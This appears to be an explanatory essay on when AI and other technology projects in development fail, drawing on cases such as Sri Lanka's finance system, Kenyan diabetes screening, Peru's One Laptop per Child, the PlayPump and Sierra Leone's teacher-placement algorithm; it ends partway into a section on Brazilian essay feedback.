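# When AI is the wrong intervention: lessons from failed development technology projects

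## Development technology projects and the decision to deploy AI

A development technology project uses computers, phones, networks or software to improve some part of life in a low- or middle-income country, such as the way a clinic keeps its records, a ministry collects tax or a farmer learns crop prices. Aid agencies and researchers call this work ICT4D, short for information and communication technology for development, and use the same name for the academic field that studies it. African governments were already using computers in the early 1960s. In the decades since, there have been many systems that staff never took up, gave up after a year, or kept using to little effect.

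Development projects used AI well before they used chatbots. *Lessons from the frontier of AI in international development*, a summary from Britain's foreign and development ministry (FCDO), covers about a decade of pilots. One used machine learning to analyse the condition of roads in Zanzibar, and another used image-reading software to help diagnose tuberculosis among South African miners. The deployer is the ministry, charity, clinic network or funder that decides whether to use a system someone else has proposed, and is responsible for it once it is in use.

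### Who pays, who builds and who runs the system

A shopkeeper who buys a till also uses it and loses money when it breaks. In development projects, the buyer and the user are often different organisations. An aid agency or development bank pays for a system, a software company or consultancy builds it, and a ministry or clinic has to run it for years.

*eGovernment in Africa* (Heeks, 2003) describes how donors can put computing projects on the agenda because they supply a significant share of many governments' income. Governments hire consultants because ministries lack people who can design systems or manage vendors, or because donors make it a condition of the money. They also hire them to lend authority to changes they have already decided on. Vendors usually know far more about the product than the officials who buy it.

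*Understanding e-government project trajectories from an actor-network perspective* (Heeks and Stanforth, 2007) follows one such arrangement in Sri Lanka. In the late 1990s the Asian Development Bank urged the Ministry of Finance to put budgeting, accounting, treasury and debt management on a single database. The bank gave a grant for the design and planned a loan for the rest. Consultants from an international accounting firm recommended packaged software at US$40 million to start and US$2 million a year afterwards. The departments that were to run the system felt little ownership of it and would not release staff to work with the consultants, and the plan collapsed in 2001. An earlier accounts system had fared much better. The bank had helped to pay for the ministry's computing then too, but the ministry's own accounts department led the project, and the system reached more than 2,000 locations.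 It was also much less ambitious, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of local leadership.

Heeks and Stanforth explained the case with a framework that the sociologists John Law and Michel Callon had built around a cancelled British military aircraft. In this framework, a project lasts only while it holds together the outsiders who supply money, expertise and political support and the insiders who make it work. In Sri Lanka, the outsiders had agreed with the ministry's leadership, but the insiders stayed away.

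### What counts as failure

A *total failure* is a system that was never put into use or was abandoned immediately. Heeks's example is a land licensing system that a municipality in Southern Africa introduced but never used, largely because it threatened powerful groups who exploited licensing for their own gain.

A *partial failure* is a system in use that missed its main goals or did significant harm. For example, when Ghana's Volta River Authority computerised its accounts and personnel work, most managers in the finance department were pleased, but some lower-level staff became bitter, and older workers in particular avoided the system.

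A *sustainability failure* is a system that works at first but collapses after a year or two. South Africa's central government set up touch-screen kiosks for remote communities in North-West Province, and people welcomed them. But the content was neither local nor up to date, use dwindled, and the kiosks were gone in less than a year. Heeks classes such cases as partial failures. A deployer has good reason to keep them separate, since an evaluator who visited in the early months would have reported a success. Heeks (1998), in *Information Technology, Government and Development*, also described a related failure, in which a pilot works but nobody can reproduce it on a larger scale. According to FCDO, Uganda was piloting more than 80 mobile health applications in 2008, and none reached national scale.

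Heeks counts a project as a success when most stakeholder groups attain their major goals without significant unwanted effects. Nzuza and Siebörger (2025), in *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects*, use a looser test, whether the project achieved its own specified goals. The two tests can give different results when the funder wrote the goals, because a system can meet every target in the grant agreement without giving its users anything they wanted.

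### How often projects fail

E-government projects put government work or services on computers and networks. In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, Heeks (2003) estimated that about 35% of such projects in developing countries were total failures, 50% partial failures and 15% successes. These are the most familiar figures in the field, and textbooks kept repeating them. For example, *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) reproduces all three percentages with their definitions.

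Heeks's 35/50/15 split is an estimate based on little evidence. At a 1998 workshop, he offered what the organisers recorded as a "guesstimate" that up to 80% of public sector systems fail in some way. His survey of the African evidence, from the same year as the 35/50/15 split, draws on a handful of studies. One, from 1992, found that almost all the World Bank projects it examined were partial failures. Another covered personnel systems in three governments, and none of the systems met its objectives. Heeks's own set of eleven e-government projects contained two total failures, nine partial failures and no successes, which does not match 35/50/15 either. He acknowledged that the evidence base was weak and that even donors rarely seemed to produce evaluation reports.

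Later figures mostly do not independently confirm Heeks's estimates. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* reports that about 30% of public sector technology projects are total failures, another 50% to 60% are partial failures, and fewer than 20% succeed. But a note attributes those numbers to the Standish Group, an American consultancy, and to Heeks himself. The World Bank also defined partial failure differently, including projects with large budget and time overruns, which Heeks's definition does not mention.

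The same report has better evidence in the Bank's ratings of roughly 530 information technology projects it funded between 1995 and 2015. The Bank rated 27% of them moderately unsatisfactory or worse, about the same share as for all its projects. But it rated only 35% of the technology projects "satisfactory" or above, against 56% of all projects. By these ratings, technology projects were no more likely than others to go badly wrong, but much more likely to be merely passable. The Bank was rating projects it had funded, and a rating given when a project closes cannot reflect a system's later collapse. Even so, 27% is far below an 85% failure rate.

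Such figures also change when people repeat them. A World Bank blog post gave the 27% as "almost a third". LIRNEasia's *how evaluations get reported* (2012), a post from an Asian policy research group, records a conference speaker's claim that the Bank's evaluators had labelled 80% of its US$4.2 billion of ICT spending a failure. The blogger had read the evaluation and could not see how anyone got that figure from it. The evaluators had written that targeted efforts to widen access were largely unsuccessful, and that private phone companies had overtaken much of the Bank's work on universal access.

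Heeks's estimate is now 23 years old and describes systems from before the smartphone. Nzuza and Siebörger, citing earlier research, report that ICT4D projects still fail more often than they succeed and that the rate has changed little. They reviewed 20 articles to learn why projects fail, not how many do. Falling short of the main goals seems to be a common result, perhaps the usual one, but nobody knows the rate well enough to use 85% as the odds against a particular AI project.

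A project's label also depends on when someone applies it. In April 2007, in the University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales*, Heeks called the £12.4 billion computing programme of Britain's National Health Service a partial failure, but said people might consider it a success in three, five or ten years. The kiosks went from success to failure within months. Sri Lanka's finance system was a total failure in 2001, but by the end of Heeks and Stanforth's fieldwork in 2005, a home-grown system had emerged that could serve as the basis for a new attempt. People can also judge the same project differently, as the managers and clerks in Ghana did. Stanforth, in *Analysing e-Government Project Failure*, treats both verdicts as subjective and often contested, and Walton and Heeks, in *Can a Process Approach Improve ICT4D Project Success?*, prefer to call success and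 failure "multiple, contingent and passing". That is sound advice for researchers, but a deployer with a contract to renew still needs a verdict, and can make it honest by stating its date and whose goals it used.

### Two kinds of AI

One kind of AI predicts a number or a label for each case. Engineers train a model on many cases with known answers, such as chest X-rays that doctors have diagnosed or households whose income surveyors have measured. For a new case, the model estimates the probability of tuberculosis or the household's income. Somebody sets a cut-off, and people on one side of it get a further test or a cash payment. Anyone who later learns the true answers can count the errors. The training cases must resemble the people the model will be used on, and in many places no one has collected such cases.

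The other kind, the language model, answers questions or gives advice. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text, and it generates a reply to whatever a nurse, farmer or pupil types or says. A pilot can start quickly because the model needs no local set of labelled cases. Its errors are harder to count. A reply can be mostly right, or right but useless if the clinic has run out of the recommended drug, or wrong but worded so confidently that it sounds right to a reader who cannot check it. A ministry that uses a language model to rank applicants for benefits should judge it as a scoring system, because its use matters more than the underlying technology.

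### The deployer's options

Proposals tend to arrive as a yes-or-no question about one product. A deployer has at least five possible answers.

An organization can decline to deploy a system. Researchers call this non-development when the decision comes before anyone builds or buys the system. FCDO mentions a team that explored facial recognition for people collecting food rations and dropped the idea because of problems with access to the database. An organization can also postpone, as Uganda's government did in 2012 when it halted pilots of electronic health systems until the country had common standards.

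One option is to reduce the project's scope. The designers of ALICE, a Brazilian system that checks public purchasing, had it flag only as many cases as human auditors could realistically follow up. Smaller projects also have a better record. In the 1992 study of World Bank projects in Africa, ambitious or complex projects were the most likely to fail.

Written rules, more staff, supplies or a simpler tool may do the job without AI. Heeks's figures from 2003 show why these alternatives deserve serious consideration. Public sector wages in Africa could be a tenth of Western wages or less, while computing cost two to three times as much as in the West. At those wages, a computer cost at least twenty times as much relative to a clerk's pay as it did in the West, so replacing clerks with computers was very unlikely to save money.

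Finally, the deployer can proceed, since refusing a system that would have worked means losing its benefits. After Nairobi's water company introduced a digital complaints system in 2013, using ordinary software rather than AI, complaints rose from about 400 a month to about 3,000, and the share the company resolved rose from 46% to 94%, according to the World Bank. FCDO cites an AI tool that searched past evaluations for lessons on Ebola in two days, a task that would once have taken weeks.

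The decision whether to deploy AI comes before questions of accuracy and fairness because both take the system as given. Accuracy is how often the output is right. Fairness, in the usual technical sense, is whether the errors fall evenly on different groups. Neither measures whether a right answer would change anything. Heeks describes a scientific information system in an East African fisheries ministry whose output officials ignored because they based their decisions on informal knowledge and politics. The World Bank reports that digital monitoring of teachers failed in Haiti, where the government had not paid them for months and they resented the added scrutiny, problems that more accurate monitoring would not have solved.

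Before testing a system's accuracy, a deployer can ask whether anyone's treatment, income or schooling would improve if the system were perfectly accurate for everyone. If not, the accuracy figures are irrelevant to the decision. If so, they matter a great deal, and a bad enough result on accuracy or fairness is itself a reason to decline. Asking this first also makes a fair comparison with alternatives more likely, because a team that has spent six months testing one vendor's model rarely gives equal consideration to hiring two more nurses.

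It helps to decide openly whether to deploy AI. FCDO observes that ethical choices in AI projects are often treated as technical ones. In the ration project, a question about scanning hungry people's faces ended up being treated as a database problem, so a later team with the same idea would learn only that the database was hard to access.

### What older failures can teach about AI

Many of the problems in older projects also apply to AI. Systems collapsed when donors, consultants or local champions moved on, and an AI service also needs someone to pay the bill and fix the login after the grant ends. Kiosks failed because their content went out of date, and advice on drug doses or crop prices goes out of date too. Across the World Bank's 530 projects, results were better in countries with stronger public institutions, even after allowing for economic growth and each project's size and length.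 Heeks attributed most failures to the design-reality gap, the mismatch between a system's design and the place where it is used. FCDO likewise wrote of the AI pilots it described that "the breakthrough was rarely the algorithm".

Lessons about cost apply less well to AI. Heeks's comparison of clerks and computers assumed that the government had to buy the machines, whereas a language model can reach people through phones they already own, at a price per answer that has been falling fast. Quality also changes quickly, so a test of last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's. A decision not to deploy because of price or poor answers should therefore have a review date, but one made because nobody can act on the answers still holds when a better model comes out. Low prices also create a risk by making pilots easy to start, and Uganda's 80 applications show how many can run at once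 without any becoming a service.

The older record may be least reliable about which tasks technology can help with. In 2016 the World Bank judged digital tools most promising for routine work, such as paying benefits or registering a business, and least promising for teaching, policing and management, which can't be reduced to written instructions. Language models are most useful for work of this second kind, so technology can probably help with more tasks now. But the Bank also considered whether citizens have an incentive to monitor the service, and whether anyone can measure the results and trace them to particular officials. Even if a tutoring program explains fractions well, parents may have no way to tell whether the school uses it.

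## Finding out what is holding results back

Even a perfectly accurate system improves lives only if the right steps follow its answer. After software detects diabetes, a clinician has to read the result and order a blood test, the clinic has to have the test and the drug, and the patient has to keep taking the drug. A deployer's first task is to write down these steps and find where people drop out.

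Proposals often start from a tool rather than from the problem it is meant to solve. At the first Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Rwanda in April 2025, attendees at a session sponsored by Google and two other organisations received a report claiming that "AI is the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa". In *AI is not Africa's savior*, Okolo (2025) objected that technology companies have a strong incentive to promote such claims because they hope to sell to African governments. The claim is also premature, because nobody can know which tool a clinic or school needs before finding out what is going wrong there.

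### Putting a rate on each step

The easiest way for a project team to list the steps is to start from the result the project is for, such as more people on treatment for diabetes, and work back one step at a time to the system's output. The team can then estimate what share of the people who reach each step go on to the next. Clinic registers, stock records and school logbooks hold many of these numbers. Where they don't, following 50 or 100 patients for a few weeks will give a rough figure, which is often enough because far more people drop out at some steps than at others.

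If N people enter the sequence and the shares are r₁, r₂, …, rₖ, the number who benefit is N × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ. Raising any one share by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, so the formula alone does not show which step to work on. But smaller shares have more room to grow. A share of 6% could in principle grow more than sixteenfold, while a share of 76% can grow by less than a third.

Some steps handle a fixed number of people rather than a share of those who reach them. A clinic with 30 test kits a month will test 30 people whether its nurses refer 40 or 400. Until someone buys more kits, finding more patients won't improve results, although choosing the 30 more carefully might. The kits are the *binding constraint*, the one shortage that keeps other improvements from raising results until it is fixed. A step that loses nearly everyone has almost the same effect, even when nothing has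 run out.

### Diabetes care in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial of an AI advice tool in a private clinic network in and around Nairobi. The tool did not significantly reduce treatment failures. The control arm, in which clinicians worked without the tool, provides data on what happened to patients at risk of type 2 diabetes under ordinary care.

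| Step | Patients | Share of the previous group | Treatments if this share reached 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as at risk | 1,578 of 2,896 | 54% | at most 1.8 times as many |
| Tested for diabetes | 92 | 5.8% | at most 17 times as many |
| Diagnosed | 33 | 36%, if all 33 were among the 92 | depends on how many have diabetes |
| Started treatment | 25 | 76% | at most 1.3 times as many |

The third row assumes that all 33 people diagnosed were among the 92 tested, which Agweyu and colleagues do not state. Some may have been tested elsewhere or may not have been in the at-risk group. If all 33 were among the 92, 100 extra at-risk flags would lead to about six tests, two diagnoses and 1.6 people starting treatment. If only 20 were, about one person would start treatment. So 1.6 is the upper limit, provided that the newly flagged patients are no likelier to have diabetes than those the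 clinics already flag. They are probably less likely to have it, since clinicians tend to spot the obvious cases first.

The number of flags anyone could add is also limited, because only 1,318 patients in the control arm were outside the at-risk group. Flagging all of them would add at most 21 treatments, and almost certainly far fewer.

There is far more room to improve testing, because clinics left 1,486 at-risk patients untested. The share diagnosed among them would be lower than the 36% diagnosis rate, because clinicians had presumably tested the most likely cases. But even if only 5% had diabetes, testing them all would put about 56 more people on treatment, more than twice the 25 who started.

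The trial figures do not explain why so few patients had a test. The clinic may have lacked kits, patients may have been unwilling to pay, or clinicians may have thought a test unnecessary for someone who came in with a cough. Each reason calls for a different remedy, and a deployer can find out which applies by asking a dozen clinicians and patients. If clinicians forget, an on-screen prompt from an AI tool could help, but it did not seem to in this trial. Clinics in the AI arm tested 74 of 1,447 at-risk patients (5.1%), and 24 people started treatment.

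Better prediction could still help clinics choose who gets a scarce test. If clinics could afford only 92 tests and a model picked 92 people who all had diabetes, about 70 would start treatment instead of 25. No real model is that accurate, but the calculation shows that prediction is worth paying for when tests are scarce, the people most in need are hard to spot, and staff will follow the model's ranking.

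The weak step can differ between two diseases in the same clinic. Clinicians in the control arm made 153 new diagnoses of high blood pressure, and only 36 of those patients, about 24%, started treatment. Some of the others may have been right to wait, since doctors often confirm high blood pressure at a second visit. Still, the problem for a tool that found more cases of high blood pressure would come after diagnosis, while for one that flagged more people for diabetes it would come before.

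### One Laptop per Child in Peru

Peru's school laptop project fixed one step completely but left the next one alone. It was part of One Laptop per Child, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab, where a team announced a sturdy "$100 laptop" for children in poor regions in 2005. Governments ended up paying about $200 per laptop, and Peru had the largest programme, with 902,000 machines. Peruvian pupils did need help with learning. *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 14% of second-grade pupils met the national standard in mathematics in 2009, and 23% in reading.

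*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) compared 319 poor rural schools, randomly assigned to receive laptops or not, after about 15 months. Schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, against 0.12 in the others. In the week before the survey, 82% of pupils in the programme schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26% elsewhere. Average scores in mathematics and language differed by 0.003 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread), which is practically zero. The margin of error rules out a gain much larger than 0.11 standard deviations.

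Cristia and colleagues then examined how laptops might have helped. Pupils did not attend more often, spend more time on homework or become more motivated. They did not read more either, although each laptop held about 200 books and only 26% of pupils in the comparison schools had more than five at home. The computers' logs showed pupils writing, playing games, using the calculator, and making music and recordings, which mostly had little to do with the tests. None of the software was directly linked to the mathematics or language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions about which program to use for which lesson.

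*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether laptops improve results when teachers have years, rather than 15 months, to learn how to use them. It followed 531 other rural schools, 296 of which received laptops from 2009, and their pupils through ten years of official records. It found no significant effect on academic performance, on completing primary or secondary school, or on going to university. For second-grade exams, the results rule out a gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations.

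There was some sign of harm. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was about one percentage point lower in the laptop schools, from a base of about 87%. *One Laptop per Child* (VoxDev, 2025), an article by the same researchers, notes that this result only just passes a lenient test of significance after adjusting for the number of outcomes examined. It would be unwise to conclude from it that laptops hold children back.

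The comparison became weaker over time because the government began giving laptops to the other schools in 2011, while machines in the original schools broke or went missing. By 2019, the other schools had 0.4 laptops per pupil. But the results were the same for the early years, when the gap in laptop access was widest.

Pupils did learn to use the laptops. In a 2013 survey of 140 of the schools, pupils in the programme scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on laptop skills. They were only slightly better with ordinary desktop computers and no better at using the internet, which few of the schools had. The shorter trial had found small gains in general reasoning, of borderline statistical significance, but the later survey found none.

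The survey also shows where the programme stalled. Teachers in laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training, but were no more skilled with computers than other teachers. An earlier draft of *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that laptop schools used computers in class for 0.8 hours a week more than the 3.7 hours in comparison schools. A summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the central challenge is often effective use rather than availability.

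Their explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. No group of schools received laptops together with better software and serious help for teachers, so nobody knows whether that combination would have raised scores. Cueto and colleagues cite encouraging studies from other developing countries, in which structured programmes, often after school and with extra teaching time, raised achievement. They also cite research on internet access in Peruvian schools, which found gains of 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations after five years. The internet may have supplied something that the laptops lacked, but the difference in results could also come from the schools or the method, since that study did not assign access at random.

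The most useful lesson for a deployer is to measure classroom use early. A progress report that counted laptops, pupils using them or teachers trained would have recorded success at every step. Only the figures for classroom use showed a problem, and a small pilot could have collected them before the government bought hundreds of thousands of machines.

### Does technology only amplify what is already there?

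In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who had worked for Microsoft, offers a general explanation for results like Peru's. He argues that technology multiplies what people are already able and willing to do, but does not add ability or good intentions. A good school gets more out of computers than a bad one, a corrupt office may become more efficient at corruption, and technology has almost no effect where people have almost no capacity to begin with.

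Toyama gives three reasons why technology tends to favour people who are already better off. First, they can afford more of it, and companies design products for customers with money. Second, they have the education and contacts to use it well. He imagines giving a university researcher and a poor farmer the same computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity; the researcher would raise far more. Third, people want different things from technology. Most people, rich or poor, use it mainly for entertainment, but those with a habit of self-improvement are more likely to use it for other things too.

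His main evidence comes from telecentres, public internet centres that governments and charities opened in poor villages. Supporters expected them to bring distance learning, remote medical care and higher incomes. A rural telecentre typically cost more than $100 a month to run. Most could not cover that, and many closed within months or a few years. Those that lasted almost always had a dedicated charity or a talented local entrepreneur behind them. Toyama made a similar point about Digital Green, which spreads farming advice through video. In a passage reproduced in the World Bank's *Technophiles, beware*, he argued that its reach depended on how many groups were already giving farmers good advice, and that buying more camcorders would not change this.

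The argument is too easy to fit to any outcome after the event. One can infer from a telecentre's survival that somebody capable was running it, or from its closure that nobody was. Testing the claim requires identifying a weak institution in advance and seeing whether technology improves it.

A payment reform in India's rural employment scheme comes close to such a test. The scheme guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid work a year, but local officials used to report more work than people had done and keep the extra wages. For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state of Andhra Pradesh as it moved payments for this scheme and for pensions from post offices to village agents, who checked recipients' identity with fingerprint readers and smartcards. The state randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people,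 made the change.

After two years, only about half of payments used the new system, but workers were already collecting their wages six to ten days sooner. Household earnings from the scheme rose by 24% while government spending on it stayed the same, because less money was lost on the way. Theft and other losses fell by an estimated 41%, or $38.5 million a year, while the system cost about $4 million a year to run.

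The fingerprint check made it harder to claim wages in someone else's name, even though the officials handling the money had bad intentions. On a strict reading of Toyama, the technology should have amplified those intentions. The gains in speed seem to have come from the new payment agents, since payments became faster even for people without cards in villages that switched. Theft fell only among people who had the cards. This comparison between people with and without cards is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers did not assign cards at random.

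But Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many Indian states and put a great deal of political effort into the project, according to VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* (2017). Elsewhere in India, a scheme to monitor nurses' attendance worked as a charity's pilot, then failed after the government took it over and people who benefited from the old arrangements undermined it. So the cards removed the need to rely on honesty at the point of payment, but the project needed determined support from higher up in government.

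Brazil's electronic voting machines are a more direct counterexample. As Muralidharan and colleagues note, the machines helped people who struggled to read and write cast valid votes, so the least educated voters gained the most, the opposite of what amplification predicts. Toyama's claim is better treated as a warning than as a law. A system can replace a specific missing ability, such as confirming someone's identity or reading a ballot, if it performs that task itself and someone with authority makes sure people use it.

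AI makes the first half of this condition easier to meet. In 2011 a computer could show a clinician medical advice, but the clinician had to find the right page and interpret it. A language model can do part of that reasoning, so it can supply some of the expertise that Toyama assumed had to be there already. But it cannot supply test kits or make anyone want to use its advice.

### When information really is the shortage

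Sometimes information is the only thing people lack. In *Can Technology End Poverty?*, Toyama (2010) accepts research by the economists Robert Jensen and Jenny Aker showing that mobile phones removed some of the information gaps that make markets in developing countries work badly. This fits his theory, because a trader who already has goods, transport and a reason to seek the best price may only need to know where to find it.

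McNulty (2026), *EHR-based risk calculator reduces 3-year diabetes risk in patients with prediabetes*, describes a diabetes programme where a lack of prediction may have been holding results back. The patients had prediabetes, meaning their blood sugar was raised but not yet in the diabetic range. A calculator used 11 items from each patient's record to estimate their chance of developing diabetes within three years and the likely benefit of either an intensive lifestyle programme or the drug metformin. Fewer patients developed diabetes when their care teams had these estimates than in a matched group with usual care. Matching cannot rule out other differences between the groups, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, the calculator linked each prediction to a treatment, whereas the Nairobi clinics lost most of their at-risk patients before they were tested.

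A deployer can look for several signs that a lack of information is the main thing holding results back. The strongest is unused capacity in later steps, such as tests on the shelf, free appointments or money left in the budget because staff cannot tell who qualifies. Another is that people act on the answers they already get. A faster diagnosis is likely to help if 80% of patients with a confirmed diagnosis start treatment, but probably not if only 10% do. It also matters how well staff manage without the system, since a model adds little if it confirms what an experienced nurse can see at a glance.

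The cheapest direct check is to have a specialist review each case for a few weeks and send the clinic the advice an ideal system would give, while someone counts how often staff act on it. This overstates what the software could do, because the specialist makes fewer mistakes and staff may take a respected colleague more seriously than a screen, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. If clinicians still test only 6% of at-risk patients when a specialist has told them whom to test, a better model is unlikely to change much, and the deployer can spend the money on finding out why they don't test.

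## Comparing AI with simpler ways to do the job

Once a deployer knows which step loses people, there are usually several ways to fix it. If clinicians forget to order diabetes tests, an AI tool could remind them, but so could a printed checklist in each patient's file or a nurse who reads through the files every evening. Comparing the AI tool with the best non-AI alternative is more useful than comparing it with doing nothing, because almost any working system looks worthwhile next to doing nothing. Some official guidance on public-sector AI calls for this comparison with non-AI alternatives.

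### The cost of each extra result

Health economists call the measure the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

extra cost per extra result = (cost of AI − cost of alternative) ÷ (result with AI − result with alternative)

Both costs must cover the same period, and both results must count the same thing. Preferably, they should count something that happens to people, such as starting treatment, rather than alerts. The numbers below are invented and describe one year in a clinic network.

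| Option | Cost | Extra people starting treatment | Cost per person, against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist and nurse review | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| AI tool | $30,000 | 125 | $240 |

The AI tool costs $240 a person, but the checklist would have reached 100 of those 125 people for $10,000. The other $20,000 pays for only 25 more people, or $800 each. If the network could spend that money on taking the checklist to clinics that lack it, at the same cost per person, about 200 more people would start treatment. If the vendor cut its price to $12,000, the extra cost would fall to $80 for each additional person, and the AI tool would be the better buy.

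When AI does no better than the alternative, there is no extra result to divide the cost difference by, and the deployer can take the cheaper option. A negative ratio can mean either that AI is cheaper and better or that it is more expensive and worse, so it helps to look at the differences in cost and results separately. Small differences are also uncertain. If each estimate in the table could be wrong by 20 people, the checklist might do better than the AI tool.

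The result depends heavily on which alternative the deployer picks. A deployer can easily choose a weak one, such as the current service with its usual shortages, and give the new money and training only to the AI. In schools, for example, a fair comparison would include the approaches that EENET's *EdTech and AI* lists as having the best evidence, such as structured pedagogy (detailed lesson plans with coaching for teachers) and targeted instruction (grouping children by what they can already do).

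### The PlayPump

The PlayPump, a children's roundabout that pumped water from a borehole into a 2,500-litre tank, shows what can happen when a project's backers skip this comparison. Companies were to rent advertising space on the tank to pay for maintenance. The PlayPump's South African developer won a World Bank award in 2000. In September 2006, US First Lady Laura Bush announced $16.4 million in funding from two American government bodies and two foundations. The charity PlayPumps International planned to install 4,000 pumps by 2010 and bring clean water to as many as 10 million people.

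UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007) put the cost of a PlayPump at about $14,000, up from $6,500 two years earlier. Buyers had received no explanation for the increase, and many partners had expected the price to fall to about $4,500. The same money would have paid for several boreholes or wells with ordinary handpumps.

The charity's website advertised up to 1,400 litres an hour from a depth of 40 metres. People UNICEF consulted in Mozambique said that filling the tank took about four hours of continuous pumping, or roughly 625 litres an hour. This estimate relies on their account, and output depends on the depth of the water. But the plan looked doubtful even at the advertised rate. It called for 4,000 pumps to serve ten million people, or 2,500 people per pump, so ten hours of non-stop play would have given each person 5.6 litres a day.

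Some PlayPumps also replaced handpumps that people liked better. At 63% of the sites UNICEF visited in Zambia, users said that they had not had a proper say or a choice of pump, and that they preferred the old one. The sample was probably small, since UNICEF's Zambian percentages (63, 38, 75 and 25) all match fractions of eight sites. Still, all the women interviewed in Zambia disliked working the roundabout, and at one site adults were paying children to play on it. These communities may have been worse off with the PlayPump than with the handpump it replaced.

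UNICEF did find that the PlayPump broke down less often than common handpumps and gave rural children somewhere to play. UNICEF recommended installing PlayPumps only at schools and similar institutions, and only on boreholes that had never had another pump, unless users asked for one. According to Columbia University's *The PlayPump* (2010), even the pump's strongest backers had admitted by 2010 that the large roll-out was not realistic.

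### Placing teachers in Sierra Leone

A simpler method can also succeed and then be recorded as AI. Sierra Leone has about 44 pupils per qualified teacher in urban centres and 76 in rural areas. EdTech Hub, an education technology research partnership, reports that influential people used to call district directors and headteachers to ask for jobs or good postings for particular teachers. In 2024 the government's Teaching Service Commission instead used an algorithm to place 2,341 newly recruited teachers.

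A design paper by Mackintosh, Ramirez and colleagues (2020), *Education Workforce Recruitment and Matching in Sierra Leone*, describes its core as a generalised version of a matching method that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. It works like this:

1. The software scores every pairing of a teacher and a school twice. The teacher's score for a school goes up if the school is in their preferred district, near home or in an area that speaks their language. The school's score for a teacher goes up with qualifications and experience, and slightly if the teacher is a woman.
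2. Each school makes offers to its highest-scoring teachers, up to the number of posts it has to fill.
3. Each teacher provisionally keeps the best offer and turns down the rest.
4. Schools with open posts make offers to the next teachers on their lists. A teacher who gets a better offer switches, which reopens the post they were holding. The rounds continue until no school with an open post has anyone left to ask.

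Suppose schools A and B each have one post, and both rank the same teacher first. She prefers B, so she turns A down, and A makes an offer to the next teacher on its list. The final match is *stable*, meaning that no teacher and school would both rather have each other than what they got. Teachers and schools therefore have little reason to arrange swaps without the commission's knowledge. The side that makes the offers gets the best stable match available to it, and Mackintosh and colleagues had the schools make the offers.

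The 2024 round was simpler than this design. The commission ranked schools by need, mainly by pupils per teacher on the government payroll, and teachers named only one preferred school. According to EdTech Hub's *Getting teachers where they are needed most* (2025), 54% of teachers got their preferred school and 7% went to a school more than 5 km from it. About 64% went to schools with more than 100 pupils per payroll teacher.

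The written rules also made it easier to refuse favours. EdTech Hub describes a senior official asking for special treatment for a teacher who had scored 43% in the licensing exam. A commission officer, who would once have feared the consequences of saying no, offered study materials instead and explained that the system made the placements.

The evidence is weaker than these results suggest. The evaluation compared teacher placement before and after the change, without a comparison group. The figures show where teachers went, but not whether they stayed or whether pupils learned more. *Outputs Register*, a list of the project's publications, records that a journal rejected a paper on the system for insufficient analytical content (Haßler, McBurnie et al., 2026).

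In EdTech Hub's *From algorithm outputs to classroom impact* (2024), Marian Abu, the commission's director of teacher management, explains that the algorithm could not send teachers to some newly approved schools, and could move their existing teachers elsewhere, because the schools had no identification number. This affected about 14% of the teachers the algorithm placed. The remedy was to issue the numbers and place the teachers again.

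### Is the matching tool AI?

In *The Best AI in Education Ministries Is a 1962 Matching Algorithm*, Wayan Vota (2026), who writes for the development technology site ICTworks, objects to an EdTech Hub brief's classification of this system as AI. The brief reports "clear evidence that centralising teacher allocation using AI algorithms can be beneficial". EdTech Hub also acknowledges that there are very few direct examples of AI tools in use at ministry level and that much of AI's promise rests on speculation or optimism. Vota accepts those limits but thinks the brief's best example belongs in another category, because the AI label could lead donors to pay for AI when the lesson is about data and governance.

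EdTech Hub's project page describes the algorithm as "informed by and improved by AI" but, in the next sentence, as applying predetermined rules and conditions. Vota could not find any public description of what the AI part does. Some older and broader definitions of AI include software that follows hand-written rules, so the label is defensible. But a donor who reads "AI" in 2026 will probably think of a trained model, and the Sierra Leone results provide very little evidence about whether a trained model would help a ministry.

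The most obvious improvements to the system do not need AI either. Gregory Elacqua, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, pointed out that teachers in Ecuador and Peru can rank ten schools or more. When applicants can list only a few, they tend to pick schools they expect to get rather than the ones they want. Longer lists would give the matching method more preferences to use. Sierra Leone also had too few teachers who passed the licensing exam, a shortage that a better matching algorithm can't fix.

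Machine learning could help with prediction. Ecuador uses it to warn teachers when their chosen schools have too many applicants, so that they can pick others. EdTech Hub reports that this has increased the number of teachers placed. In Sierra Leone, up to a fifth of teachers do not take up remote postings. A model that predicted which teachers would go and stay might be useful, provided that the commission first tried asking teachers directly.

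### Essay feedback in Brazil

Essay marking is harder to reduce to written rules. Brazil's national university entrance exam, which about 70% of final-year school students took in 2019, includes an essay scored out of 1,000. The gap between public and private schools is wider on the essay than on any other part of the exam. Letrus, a Brazilian company, has an online platform that assesses practice essays with a model trained on scored examples. *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2020) tested the platform in 178 public schools with about 19,000 students in the state of Espírito Santo.

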